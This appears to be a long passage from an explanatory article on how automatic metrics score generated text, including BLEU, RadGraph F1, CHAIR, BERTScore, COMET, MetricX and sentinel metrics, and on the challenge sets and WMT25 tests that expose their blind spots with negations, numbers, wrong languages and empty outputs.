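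Running code takes more preparation than counting n-grams, because somebody has to write the tests and set up an isolated environment where untrusted programs can do no damage. Ren and colleagues objected that the method needs separate preparation for each programming language and compiler. Evtikhiev and colleagues expected similarity metrics to remain in use because tests can miss partial progress. Two programs can both fail every test even though one needs only a small correction, and a weak model may pass too few tests to show whether it has improved.

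Tests can also miss errors. The function that subtracts the tax passes any test in which the tax is zero. If a test is correct, failing it proves that a program is wrong, but passing it shows only that the program handled the cases tested. The overlap in HumanEval is still solid evidence against BLEU, because the failing programs were certainly wrong and many of them scored well. Developers also use test results as rewards when they train models, which makes gaps in the tests more serious.

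### Findings in radiology reports

Nobody can run a radiology report, but much of its content consists of findings that the radiologist either saw or ruled out. This makes "no" one of its most important words. Suppose a candidate copies a 40-word reference but drops one "no" from the middle. All 39 remaining words match. The gap spoils one bigram, two 3-grams and three 4-grams, assuming that none of the new sequences occurs elsewhere in the reference:

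BLEU = e^(1 − 40/39) × (39/39 × 37/38 × 35/37 × 33/36)^(1/4) ≈ 0.93

Dropping "the" from the same place would lower the score by exactly as much.

*RadEval* (2025) describes how researchers moved from BLEU and ROUGE to metrics that compare diseases, then to graphs of findings, and recently to language models. A common disease-based method uses CheXbert, a program that labels a report for 14 observations, such as an enlarged heart or "no finding". *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* explains that researchers calculate precision, recall and F1 from these labels. Some studies use all 14 observations and others only the five main ones, which makes their results hard to compare. A report that puts a collapsed lung on the wrong side gets the same labels as a correct one.

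RadGraph F1 covers a wider range of findings. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* sets out the steps:

1. A trained model turns each report into a graph. The nodes are body parts and observations, and the links are relations between them, such as where an observation is located.
2. A program counts the nodes with the same words and the same label in both graphs. The label also records whether an observation is present, absent or uncertain.
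3. It counts the links that have the same type and connect matching nodes.
4. It calculates one F1 score for the nodes and another for the links, and averages them.

Suppose the reference is "there is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax", meaning neither fluid around the lung nor a collapsed lung. If the model labels everything correctly, the graph has three nodes ("pleural", "effusion" and "pneumothorax") and one link, which locates the effusion.

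| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| there is pleural effusion or pneumothorax | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| no pneumothorax or pleural effusion | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

In the false report, only "pleural" matches, because the other two nodes have changed from absent to present. The link doesn't match either, since one of its ends has changed. The score is therefore (1/3 + 0) ÷ 2, or 0.17. The correct report has the same graph as the reference.

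Feiyang Yu and colleagues in Pranav Rajpurkar's laboratory, who developed RadGraph F1, compared metrics with radiologists' error counts. For each of 50 chest X-ray reports, they used each of four metrics to pick the best match from about 185,000 other reports. Six radiologists then counted the errors in these matches. The BLEU matches contained an average of 0.81 false findings per report, compared with 0.48 for BERTScore and 0.43 for RadGraph F1. The CheXbert matches had twice as many location errors as the BLEU matches.

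Overall agreement was less impressive. In the preliminary results of 2022, Kendall's τ between the scores and the number of errors was 0.50 for BERTScore and 0.46 for RadGraph F1, BLEU and CheXbert. In another test, BLEU and RadGraph F1 ranked every real report-writing system above a program that picked reports at random, but BERTScore, despite agreeing most closely with the radiologists, did not. The developers also combined metrics into a score called RadCliQ, which predicts the number of errors a radiologist would count. Health Imaging's *New scoring systems help grade the accuracy of AI-generated radiology reports* covers the published version, in which RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ correlated more strongly with radiologists' evaluations than earlier metrics did.

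RadGraph F1 still depends on how each finding is worded. "Pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung" are different nodes, though they mean the same thing. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* notes that BERTScore can recognise such rewordings but may also reward plausible false statements. Degrees of doubt are also hard to extract, because one uncertainty label covers both a remote possibility and a probable diagnosis. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* therefore combines RadGraph F1 with BERTScore and CheXbert, and warns that similarity metrics can give high scores to fluent reports that swap left and right or misstate certainty.

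Extraction tools may also work less well on another hospital's reports. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes uneven results from CheXbert on a new dataset. The system's developers therefore built their own labelling tool with a language model. They also had five radiologists assess 300 cases.

### Objects in image captions

For captions, the check can be as simple as a list of objects. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), by Rohrbach and colleagues, introduced CHAIR, which has two versions:

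CHAIRᵢ = objects mentioned that are not in the image ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences that mention such an object ÷ all sentences

The list of objects for each photograph combines object labels with the objects named in human captions, because using either source alone made too many correct mentions look false. If a photograph shows a man at a table and the model's caption is "a man and a dog at a table", CHAIRᵢ is 1/3 because one of the three objects named, the dog, is not in the photograph.

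Researchers still use CHAIR to evaluate models that describe images, for example in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026). It covers only objects, as *Paying More Attention to Image* (2024) points out, so a caption can get colours, numbers and actions wrong without affecting the score. "A dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog" receive the same score. A system can also improve its score by mentioning fewer objects.

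Most writing has no equivalent of a unit test or an object list. Someone could check the names and dates in a translated novel or a summary of a debate, but that would not show whether the translation kept the irony or the summary was fair to both sides.

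## How learned metrics work, and how they score deliberately damaged translations

Most translations have no test suite or list of findings to check, so researchers who wanted a metric sensitive to meaning turned to neural networks that represent each word as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. BLEU treats "fracture" and "break" as unrelated strings, but their vectors can be similar, so a learned metric can give credit for the match.

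### BERTScore

Tianyi Zhang and colleagues introduced a deliberately simple metric of this kind in *BERTScore* (2019). It uses BERT, a network that Google trained to fill in missing words, or a similar network. The program splits the candidate and the reference into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network then turns the candidate's m tokens into vectors c₁ to cₘ and the reference's n tokens into vectors r₁ to rₙ. Each vector depends on the surrounding words, so "right" has one vector in "the right wrist" and another in "the right answer".

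The program measures the similarity of two tokens by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sᵢⱼ = (cᵢ · rⱼ) ÷ (|cᵢ| × |rⱼ|)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), which used BERTScore to check a language model's text about air quality, sets out the remaining steps. The program pairs each candidate token with the most similar reference token and averages the similarities, which gives precision. For recall it starts from the reference tokens instead:

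P = (1 ÷ m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

R = (1 ÷ n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

This is called greedy matching because the program picks the best partner for each token separately and can use the same partner twice. *BERTScore* recommends the F1 value for translation.

The reference about the wrist, "the scan shows no fracture in the left wrist", shows what the method gains and what it still misses. One candidate has "no break" in place of "no fracture", and another has "a fracture". Suppose the eight unchanged words each have a similarity of 0.97 with their counterparts, "break" has 0.85 with "fracture", and "a" has 0.80 with "no". The numbers are invented, but "a" and "no" do fill the same place in a sentence, so similar vectors would be no surprise. Precision, recall and F1 are then all equal:

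"no break": (8 × 0.97 + 0.85) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.957

"a fracture": (8 × 0.97 + 0.80) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.951

The harmless rewording now scores only slightly higher than the false report, because averaging limits the penalty. Even if "a" and "no" had a similarity of 0, the false report would still score 0.86, and in a 40-word report the same error would leave the score at about 0.95. The correct sentence "imaging found that the left wrist is not broken", which BLEU scored at zero, would get partial credit for "imaging" and "broken". To beat the false report, it would need an average similarity above 0.95, which is hard to reach for a sentence with a different structure.

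Hanna and Bojar tested BERTScore on errors of this sort in 2021. They found that it can detect differences in important content words but responds less to smaller errors, especially if the candidate resembles the reference in wording or style. BLEU has the same weakness to a greater degree.

### BLEURT, COMET and MetricX

BERT learned from text alone, and nobody taught it which differences matter to a reader. Trained metrics add that step. Their developers start from a similar network, attach a small component that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole network until its output is close to the scores that people gave to the same translations. For N rated translations, training typically reduces the average squared error:

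loss = (1 ÷ N) × Σₖ (predicted scoreₖ − human scoreₖ)²

WMT's yearly evaluations supplied most of the ratings. The main trained metrics differ in what the network receives:

| Metric | Texts it compares | Human ratings used in training |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | candidate and reference | WMT ratings |
| COMET-22 | source, candidate and reference | WMT direct assessments from 2017–2019 and a further collection |
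| COMETKiwi | source and candidate | the same as COMET-22 |
| MetricX-25 | source and candidate, with a reference if there is one | WMT direct assessments from 2015–2023 and MQM scores from 2020–2023 |

BLEURT, which Sellam, Das and Parikh published in 2020, processes the candidate and the reference together as one input. Because human ratings were scarce, they first trained it on millions of artificial sentence pairs, made by dropping words, filling in blanks or translating a sentence into another language and back. The targets included the pairs' BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values, so BLEURT learned to imitate the older metrics before it was trained on human ratings.

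COMET turns the source, the candidate and the reference into one vector each. It multiplies and subtracts these vectors element by element to show where the candidate differs from the other two texts, and a small network converts the result into a score. COMET can therefore compare the candidate with the source directly, but its score depends far more on the reference. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) found this in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* by swapping in unrelated texts.

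COMETKiwi needs no reference translation, so it can score any new text without anyone paying a translator for one. Because it has no reference to compare with, it needs a network trained on many languages, which gives an English sentence and its Chinese translation similar representations. A good metric can lose little accuracy by working without a reference. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, tested MetricX-25 with and without a reference on English–German data from 2024. Its accuracy in ranking translations of the same passage was 55.5% with the reference and 54.8% without.

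MetricX-25 is built on Gemma 3, an open 12-billion-parameter language model from Google. Its developers train it first on direct assessments, then on a mixture of direct assessments and MQM scores. Each input names the source and target languages, including the dialect where that matters, so that the network can learn when untranslated text is appropriate. Because some kinds of failure are too rare in the WMT data, the training data also includes artificial bad translations, such as ones with missing or surplus content and fluent ones unrelated to the source. Many of these are labelled with the worst possible score.

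Such additions address a general weakness of the method. If one translation in a thousand reverses the meaning, those cases add little to the average error, so training barely changes how the network scores them. The network also learns its raters' habits. If a rater overlooks a wrong number in a smooth sentence, as many WMT annotators did, the network learns from a score that doesn't penalize the error.

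Trained metrics also depend on the languages in their training data. For WMT25, Senyu Li and colleagues collected human adequacy scores for 11 language pairs involving African languages. Lavie and colleagues report that most metrics' correlations with these scores were below 0.4, and about 0.1 for Portuguese–Emakhuwa. MetricX-25 was the strongest trained entry, but chrF, which only counts matching characters, did about as well.

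Still, these metrics largely fixed the problem they were built to solve. A good translation no longer loses most of its score for using different words from the reference, because the metrics can match sentences that share a meaning but few words. This probably explains much of COMET's advantage over BLEU in Microsoft's comparison of thousands of systems. But matching synonyms such as "broken" and "fractured" is a different task from detecting that one small word has reversed a diagnosis.

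### Damaging a translation on purpose

To test that ability, researchers take a correct translation and change one thing in it, such as a number, a name, a negation or a clause. They score both versions and look at the difference:

drop = score of the correct version − score of the damaged version

The researchers introduced the error, so they know which version is worse and need no human ratings. If the score drops, the metric ranked the two versions correctly. It is harder to decide whether the drop is large enough, because metrics use different scales. Lavie and colleagues' guide to meaningful differences between systems gives a threshold of 0.014 for average BERTScore and 0.017 for COMET-22, so a small drop in these metrics can matter.

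Comparing a metric's response to damage with its response to harmless changes is a better test. *Pushing the Right Buttons* (2021) applied both meaning-preserving and meaning-altering changes to the same machine translations. A good reference-free metric should lower its score slightly or not at all for the harmless changes and much more for the harmful ones. On average, the metrics in the study did so, which is evidence that they respond to meaning. But even metrics that correlated well with human ratings largely missed some kinds of meaning error.

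*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the same design on a wider range of texts. The researchers introduced many kinds of errors into translations, summaries and stories, and checked whether each score fell in proportion to the damage. BERTScore was unreliable on summaries that had been cut short. MAUVE, which compares a collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human-written ones, hardly changed when the errors were at the beginning or in the middle of a text, so someone using it to compare two story-writing systems could miss a serious fault there.

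DEMETR, which Karpinska and colleagues released in 2022, covers translation in more detail. It contains about 31,000 examples translated into English from 10 languages, with 35 kinds of changes to meaning, grammar and word forms. Each example pairs a real translation with a damaged version that differs in only one respect. Learned metrics did substantially better than string metrics, so the move to neural networks helped with errors as well as paraphrases. But they were more sensitive to some errors than to others. BERTScore fell clearly when a word was left untranslated and much less when the gender changed. COMET responded far more to repeated words than to a change of verbal aspect, such as "was writing" for "wrote".

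This unevenness matters because a reader would rank the errors differently. A repeated word looks bad but usually leaves the meaning clear, while a change from "he" to "she" leaves a fluent sentence about the wrong person. In the same year, Amrhein and Sennrich found that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names, and that adding artificial examples of these errors to its training data didn't fully fix the problem.

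*ACES* (2022), by Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, extended the approach to 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of accuracy error. Its makers adapted existing tests of translation systems and added new examples, some written by hand and some produced by a program. Each example has a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. The metric passes if it gives the good translation the higher score, and its overall result is a version of Kendall's τ:

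τ = (correct choices − wrong choices) ÷ (correct choices + wrong choices)

A metric that chooses correctly in 80 of 100 pairs gets 0.6, and one that guesses gets about 0.

Reference-based metrics struggled most when the incorrect translation was worded more like the reference than the good translation was. Suppose the reference is "the scan shows no fracture in the left wrist", the good translation is "imaging found that the left wrist is not broken", and the incorrect one is "the scan shows no fracture in the right wrist". The incorrect translation matches the reference in every word but "right". *ACES* (2023), which repeated the test with newer metrics, varied this overlap in examples with wrong numbers and names. As the incorrect translation shared more wording with the reference and less with the good translation, correlations fell much more steeply for reference-based metrics than for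 reference-free ones. The same pattern had appeared a year earlier. Replacing word counts with vectors had reduced the reward for copying the reference but had not removed it.

Moghe and colleagues later tested 47 metrics on ACES. According to Gain and colleagues, the study found that reference-based metrics often failed to use the source and that surface similarity to the reference distorted their scores. Many of the examples had an ambiguous reference, so only the source showed which candidate was right.

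### From a failed example to a failure rate

Like the constructed sentences used to test BLEU, damaged translations can show that a metric misses a particular kind of error, but not how often this affects real scores. Suppose a metric misses 40% of wrong numbers. If a translation system gets a number wrong in one sentence out of ten, the metric will miss an average of 40 errors per 1,000 sentences, but if the system makes that mistake only once in 1,000 sentences, the average falls to 0.4.

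A metric may also pass every example and still fail on errors that nobody included. *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017), which built such examples to test translation systems, acknowledged a related limit. Its annotators answered one yes-or-no question per sentence, so a translation passed if it handled the targeted difficulty correctly, even if the rest was faulty. The sentences were kept short to make this less common.

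Damage is also easier to produce than realistic errors. For *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) needed examples in Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks. They took 2,000 passages, left 1,000 intact and altered the rest with random punctuation errors, missing or extra words, and fragments of source text. They called the result "nowhere near equivalent" to real data. Current language models rarely drop random words. They are more likely to produce a fluent sentence with a wrong fact in it, and constructing an example of that error requires someone who knows the language.

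### Fluent drift and other failures at WMT25

WMT has tried to make these tests harder by turning them into a competition. Research groups submit examples they expect metrics to score incorrectly, the metrics' developers run their metrics on them without knowing the intended answers, and the groups analyse the results. Four groups took part in 2025, and WMT invited new sets of examples in 2026.

CoDrift, by Tan and colleagues, contains 3,326 items in three language pairs. Each translation starts faithfully and then drifts into fluent content that is not in the source. A translation might correctly report that a council has approved a new bridge, then describe the history of the river. Tan and colleagues had a language model write several continuations for each source sentence, and systematically varied their length and how close they stayed to the topic. COMETKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy, another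 learned metric, often gave these translations high scores.

MetricX's training data already included fluent but unrelated translations, but a translation that drifts from its source partway through is harder to recognise because part of it is right. The topic and many of the names still fit, and the language is natural throughout. If a network condenses the whole passage into one representation, the faithful opening may outweigh the invented ending. A person comparing the two texts would see where the translation departs from the source.

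Language-model translators sometimes add text of their own. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes outputs that contain an apology instead of a translation, and others that put "Certainly!" or a label before the translation. The hardest additions to detect are extra words or phrases in otherwise fluent translations, which similarity scores don't reliably catch. Some additions are correct, such as a spelled-out acronym, so a metric can't simply penalize all of them.

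In *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) looked at cruder failures. They saved six versions of a Japanese–Chinese translation system during training, from an early one that produced repetitive nonsense to later ones of middling quality. COMETKiwi, MetricX-25 and UvA-MT, a reference-free entry, had trouble ranking the worst versions. UvA-MT scored the nonsense about level with the high-quality systems entered in WMT. This may be because it scores a translation by the average probability that a language model gives to its tokens, and repetition makes each next token easy to predict.

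Knowles and colleagues also scored translations when one side was empty, using 10 punctuation marks, 10 words, 10 phrases and 10 longer passages. When the source and the reference were empty, everything in the candidate was invented, and string metrics gave it zero. UvA-MT and Polycand-2, a relative of COMET, gave higher scores to longer inventions, and some of the longest scored near the middle of the range for real translations. When the source had text but the candidate was empty, MetricX-25 gave the candidate a middling score. The metric mr7.2.1, which prompts a version of Gemma 3, gave most empty candidates very low scores but scored some in the top half of its range.

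A line of code can filter out empty translations, so these results matter mainly as a warning. A network trained on ordinary translations hasn't learned how to score an empty one, so the score it gives is close to arbitrary. Its scores could also be arbitrary for less obvious failures that were missing from its training data.

GAMBIT+, another of the 2025 sets, tested a difference that should not affect the score. Filandrianos and colleagues wrote pairs of translations that differ only in the grammatical gender of a person in a given job, where the source leaves the gender open. Every metric they analysed gave significantly different scores to the two versions. On a normalised scale, the average gap was under 4% for the Polycand metrics but over 100% for UvA-MT. Most metrics favoured the masculine version, though the feminine version often scored higher for jobs such as nursing and cleaning,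 so a preference for familiar phrasing can be mistaken for a judgment about accuracy.

### The right meaning in the wrong language

Reference-free metrics are possible because a network can give similar representations to sentences with the same meaning in different languages. For the same reason, these metrics can score a sentence in the wrong language as an excellent translation.

Knowles and colleagues tested this with 18 passages to be translated from Japanese into Chinese. One candidate translation was entirely in English, and the other mixed English and Chinese so that someone who knew both languages could read it.

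| Metric | Higher score for the mixed text | Higher score for the English text |
|---|---|---|
| mr7.2.1 | 18 | 0 |
| Polycand-2 | 17 | 1 |
| MetricX-25 | 2 | 16 |
| COMETKiwi | 1 | 17 |
| UvA-MT | 1 | 17 |

BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and the other baselines with access to the Chinese reference gave the mixed text the higher score every time. MetricX-25 did not, even though its input names the target language. The sample is small, but each metric was almost completely consistent. The English text conveyed the full meaning, because it was the original for both the Japanese and the Chinese translations, but a reader who knows only Chinese would understand some of the mixed text and none of the English.

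Real systems made similar mistakes, such as the WMT25 translations in the wrong dialect or script that had passed the automatic filter. Others were a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri. The table shows how well learned metrics did in Lavie and colleagues' test of detecting useless translations, measured by F1:

| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98% | 78% | 86% |
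| COMETKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| BERTScore | 84% | 51% | 50% |
| MetricX-25 | 77% | 37% | 49% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| Baseline that never saw the translation | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The Arabic figures are unimpressive compared with the last row, because so many of the Arabic translations were useless that flagging nearly all of them gave a good score. On Serbian, the learned metrics did much better than BLEU but far worse than a person, who can recognise the wrong alphabet at a glance. Unlike the constructed examples, these translations were ordinary entries in a translation competition, so they show that the failure happens in practice.

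The problem extends beyond translation metrics. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) examined language models that were supposed to write three Indian languages in Latin letters, as many people do in text messages. It scored the answers with BGE-M3, which compares texts in different languages by their vectors. Answers that merely copied the English scored a perfect 1.000, and answers with whole paragraphs in the native script scored 0.80 to 0.84, though native speakers rejected both. The scores still ranked the models correctly, but they were badly wrong for individual failures. BERTScore and BGE-M3 also differed by more than 0.15 on 44% of the answers.

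In these cases the metrics rewarded meaning and did not penalize a failure of form. This is consistent with the other findings, because a similarity score measures closeness along whatever dimensions the network represents, and it may not represent either the required script or a reversed negation strongly.

### Metrics that look for the error

One remedy is to have a metric locate errors before or while it scores a translation. xCOMET, a successor to COMET, predicts a translation's overall quality, marks the faulty passages and labels how severe the errors are. This makes a low score easier to check, since a user can see whether it reflects a wrong number or only the style. In the 2023 ACES test of real-world knowledge, a version of xCOMET was the only reference-based metric that did about as well as some of the middling reference-free ones.

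xCOMET's error marks are still unreliable. At WMT25, Lavie and colleagues compared them with human annotators' marks, character by character, giving half credit for an error with the wrong severity. Averaged over 16 language pairs, the larger version of xCOMET had a precision of 21% and a recall of 13%, far below a second human annotator. For English–Egyptian Arabic, where people often marked the entire text because it was in the wrong dialect, xCOMET's F1 was 12% and the second annotator's was 78%. Its true precision may be somewhat higher, since annotators overlook many errors themselves, but it finds only about an eighth of what they did mark, which is too little for it to serve as a safeguard.

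Chen and Eger tried a different fix in 2022 with MENLI. They argued that metrics such as BERTScore miss factual errors partly because they measure similarity, and that a metric should instead use entailment, the relation that SummaC tests between an article and its summary. "The scan shows a fracture" is very similar to "the scan shows no fracture", but neither sentence implies the other. Their entailment metrics were much more robust than similarity metrics on deliberately damaged texts. They did worse than the best existing metrics on standard translation benchmarks, perhaps because most of the differences there don't involve contradictions. Combining the two kinds of metric improved robustness by 15% to 30% and raised agreement with human ratings.

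## Tests in which the metric or the answer lacks needed information

Researchers can test whether a metric responds to errors by damaging a translation. They can also remove information that a good answer or a sound judgment requires, and check whether the score falls. Someone who sees only the translation "the scan shows a fracture in the left wrist" can tell that it is good English, but not whether it is correct. If a metric given only the translation still agrees with human raters, the agreement must come from something other than a comparison of meanings.

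### Answers that make no use of the evidence

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, ran such a test on programs that write paragraph-length answers to questions such as how jellyfish function without brains. The questions and the human answers came from Reddit. Most of the newer systems wrote their answers using passages retrieved from Wikipedia. A public leaderboard scored these answers against the human ones with ROUGE-L, and Krishna and colleagues' own system ranked first.

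The researchers then replaced the retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia, and ROUGE-L barely changed, from 24.42 to 24.20. Human raters hardly noticed a difference either, so the metric was not at fault. They preferred the answers based on relevant passages 40% of the time and those based on random passages 33% of the time, and called the rest ties. The system made almost no use of the passages it retrieved. One likely reason is that at least 81% of the test questions the researchers checked had a paraphrase in the training data, so the system could rely on answers it had already learned. Even the leaderboard's combined score for retrieval and writing did not measure whether an answer used the passages, so someone could have submitted one system's passages with another system's answers.

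ROUGE-L did worse on answers with no relevant content. Krishna and colleagues tested one baseline that repeated the question five times and another that returned the answer to a random training question. The table compares these baselines with two earlier retrieval systems, RAG and BART + DPR, on the validation questions.

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| Answer to a random question | 16.2 |
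| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| Question repeated five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

On the separate test questions, the repeated question scored 16.9, still above RAG's 14.1 but slightly below BART + DPR's 17.4. Repeating the question supplies names and nouns that a real answer is likely to contain, and longer texts tend to score higher on this task. The random answer has only the forum's style and common words. For a question about shielding electronics, an answer about "fast lanes" scored 19.4, while a relevant human answer scored 18.6.

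The longest human answer also scored below the system's answers, although raters preferred it 68% of the time and the system's answer 14% of the time. The human answer scored low partly because people who reply on the forum can read earlier answers and may avoid repeating them, which reduces the overlap between human answers. This doesn't explain the high scores of the two baselines, neither of which answers the question. Krishna and colleagues recommended that researchers also report a control with random passages.

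Automated essay graders had a similar weakness long before. Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade, from the 1960s, predicted teachers' marks from features a computer could count, such as essay length. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which produced grammatical nonsense from up to three keywords. Commercial grading programs gave its essays high marks. When students write in earnest, long essays with a rich vocabulary are often good, so a program's marks could match teachers' marks on ordinary essays and still be wrong on nonsense ones.

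### Metrics that never receive the source or the translation

In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (2024), Perrella, Proietti and colleagues built "sentinel metrics" to test the metrics themselves. These are neural networks trained on human ratings from WMT, much as COMET is, but each receives only one text. The candidate-only sentinel receives the translation without the source or a reference, so it can judge fluency but can't check adequacy. The source-only sentinel predicts the translation's quality without receiving the translation.

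Both did very well on the Chinese–English data from WMT 2023. The table gives Pearson correlations with human scores, calculated both across all translations and as an average of the separate correlations for each source passage's translations. The judge GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to list a translation's errors.

| Metric | All translations together | Same source passage |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 | 0.421 |
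| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.580 | 0.201 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 | 0.000 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.434 |
| COMET | 0.396 | 0.364 |
| BLEU | 0.119 | 0.208 |

The source-only sentinel beat COMET and GPT-4 in the middle column because some passages are harder to translate than others. Suppose raters give two translations of an easy passage 95 and 90 points, and two translations of a hard one 60 and 50. A metric that gives every translation of the easy passage 90 and every translation of the hard one 60 has a 0.98 correlation with the raters, even though it doesn't rank the two translations of either passage. Comparing only translations of the same passage removes this advantage, and WMT has since adopted that rule on Perrella and colleagues' recommendation.

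The trained metrics may have learned the same shortcut. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel's scores (0.750) than with human scores (0.650). Perrella and colleagues acknowledged that similar networks trained on largely the same data would resemble each other anyway. But they also found that XCOMET-Ensemble almost never gave more than 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, even though human raters had found many of those perfect or nearly so. Longer passages contain more errors on average, so a network can reduce its training error by giving all of them lower scores.

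### The candidate-only sentinel and GPT-4.1

Lavie and colleagues included both types of sentinel at WMT25, where translations competed only with others of the same passage. The candidate-only sentinel still scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 at the segment level:

| Scorer | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.193 | 0.509 |

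By this measure, GPT-4.1, which could read the source, was no better at ranking translations of a passage than a network that had no information about what the passage said. A segment-level score of about 0.49 is therefore no evidence that a scorer compares meanings. GPT-4.1 may still have judged more than fluency, because the two scored very differently at the system level, where an uninformative metric gets about 0.5.

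Some serious faults are also visible in the translation alone. In detecting useless translations into Bhojpuri, many of which mixed languages, the candidate-only sentinel had an F1 of 54% and GPT-4.1 had 39%. But for Serbian, GPT-4.1 had 74% and the sentinel had 32%.

The treatment of ties may have put GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage. A correctly predicted tie counts as much as a correctly ordered pair, and each metric's threshold for a tie is chosen to maximize its accuracy on the test data. A neural metric's scores have many decimal places, so small changes to the threshold can adjust how many ties it predicts, but no threshold can separate translations that a judge has given exactly the same score.

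Suppose raters prefer one translation in 8 out of 10 pairs and call the other 2 pairs ties. A judge orders 5 of the 8 correctly and ties the other 3. It also ties one of the 2 pairs that the raters tied, so its accuracy is (5 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.6. Adding a tiny random number to each of its scores provides no information about the translations, but it breaks the ties if the threshold is zero. The judge then loses its one correct tie but, on average, correctly orders half of the 3 pairs it had wrongly tied, so its expected accuracy rises to (5 + 1.5) ÷ 10 = 0.65.

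Perrella and colleagues added noise to GEMBA-MQM. The noisy version significantly outperformed the original when ties in the human scores were rare. If all those ties were removed from the data, the noisy version would have ranked second among the metrics they compared, and the original second to last.

Human raters at WMT25 tied only about 19% of translation pairs on average. This figure is the accuracy of the source-only sentinel, which gives every translation of a passage the same score and so is right only when the raters tied. GPT-4.1 trailed the candidate-only sentinel by just 0.005, a gap that a small handicap could explain, depending on how often GPT-4.1 repeated a score.

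Accuracy also ignores the size of a difference. A metric gets as much credit for marking down a translation with one awkward phrase as for marking down one that is missing half the text. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) proposed calculating the score difference between every two translations of the same passage, then correlating the metric's differences with the raters' over all passages at once. On English–German data from 2024, this lowered the candidate-only sentinel from 6th to 16th out of 26.

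| Metric | Accuracy with ties | Correlation of differences |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.530 | 0.443 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.517 | 0.223 |
| GEMBA-ESA, a GPT-based judge | 0.507 | 0.319 |
| BLEU | 0.431 | 0.151 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.429 | 0.000 |

As at WMT25, the sentinel was slightly more accurate than a GPT-based judge, but it did much worse when the size of differences counted. The source-only sentinel gets all its accuracy from scoring every pair as a tie, and BLEU's accuracy was only 0.002 higher.

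To find the cause, Dilanni and Deutsch built an ideal detector for each type of error in the human annotations, one that caught every error of that type and no others. Detectors of frequent errors scored better under accuracy, and detectors of heavily penalised errors did under the correlation of differences. Many of the frequent errors are small faults of fluency, which a network can find without the source. A single extreme score can distort the correlation of differences, but language-model judges led WMT's 2026 segment-level results under a measure of this kind.

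### Swapping the source or the reference

Some metrics receive the source, the candidate and the reference together, which doesn't show how much each text affects the score. Gain and colleagues measured this on 6,902 correct translations from the ACES challenge set, in 14 translation directions. They left each translation unchanged and replaced either its source or its reference with one from an unrelated example:

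source effect = original score − score with an unrelated source

reference effect = original score − score with an unrelated reference

For German–English, COMET's average score was 0.8898 with the right texts, 0.8459 with an unrelated source and 0.4280 with an unrelated reference:

source effect = 0.8898 − 0.8459 ≈ 0.044

reference effect = 0.8898 − 0.4280 ≈ 0.462

Replacing the reference here changes COMET's score about 10.5 times as much as replacing the source. The candidate loses about half its score when the reference is unrelated, although it is still a correct translation of the source. When the source is unrelated, the candidate is no longer a translation of it, but the score drops very little. Over all translation directions, the ratio was 10.43, and replacing the reference had the larger effect in 99.54% of the examples.

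Newer metrics were more balanced:

| Metric | Reference effect ÷ source effect | Examples with a larger reference effect |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 10.43 | 99.5% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.50 | 96.2% |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | 1.34 | 74.9% |

MetricX's average hides a difference between directions, with a ratio of 1.68 for translations into English and 0.99 for translations out of English. The metric may depend more on whichever text is in English, but every direction in the test had English on one side, so Gain and colleagues could not separate the effect of the language from the effect of the text's role.

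Unrelated texts are an extreme case, since a real reference is more likely to be awkward or slightly wrong. The experiment therefore measures how much a metric's score depends on each text, not how often the metric misjudges a translation. Gain and colleagues also point out that a score can change sharply when the source changes, even if the metric doesn't capture the meaning of either version.

Gain and colleagues argue that the source should carry the most weight because adequacy means preserving its meaning. Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where "his" could refer to either man. If the reference makes it Mohan's proposal, a metric that relies on the reference will penalize a translation that keeps the ambiguity. Such a metric can also reward a mistake that appears in both the reference and the translation, since only the source reveals it. They therefore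 want researchers to treat reference-free metrics as a primary way to measure adequacy, not as a fallback for when no reference is available. They suggest that a language-model judge could first compare the translation with the source and receive the reference only afterwards.

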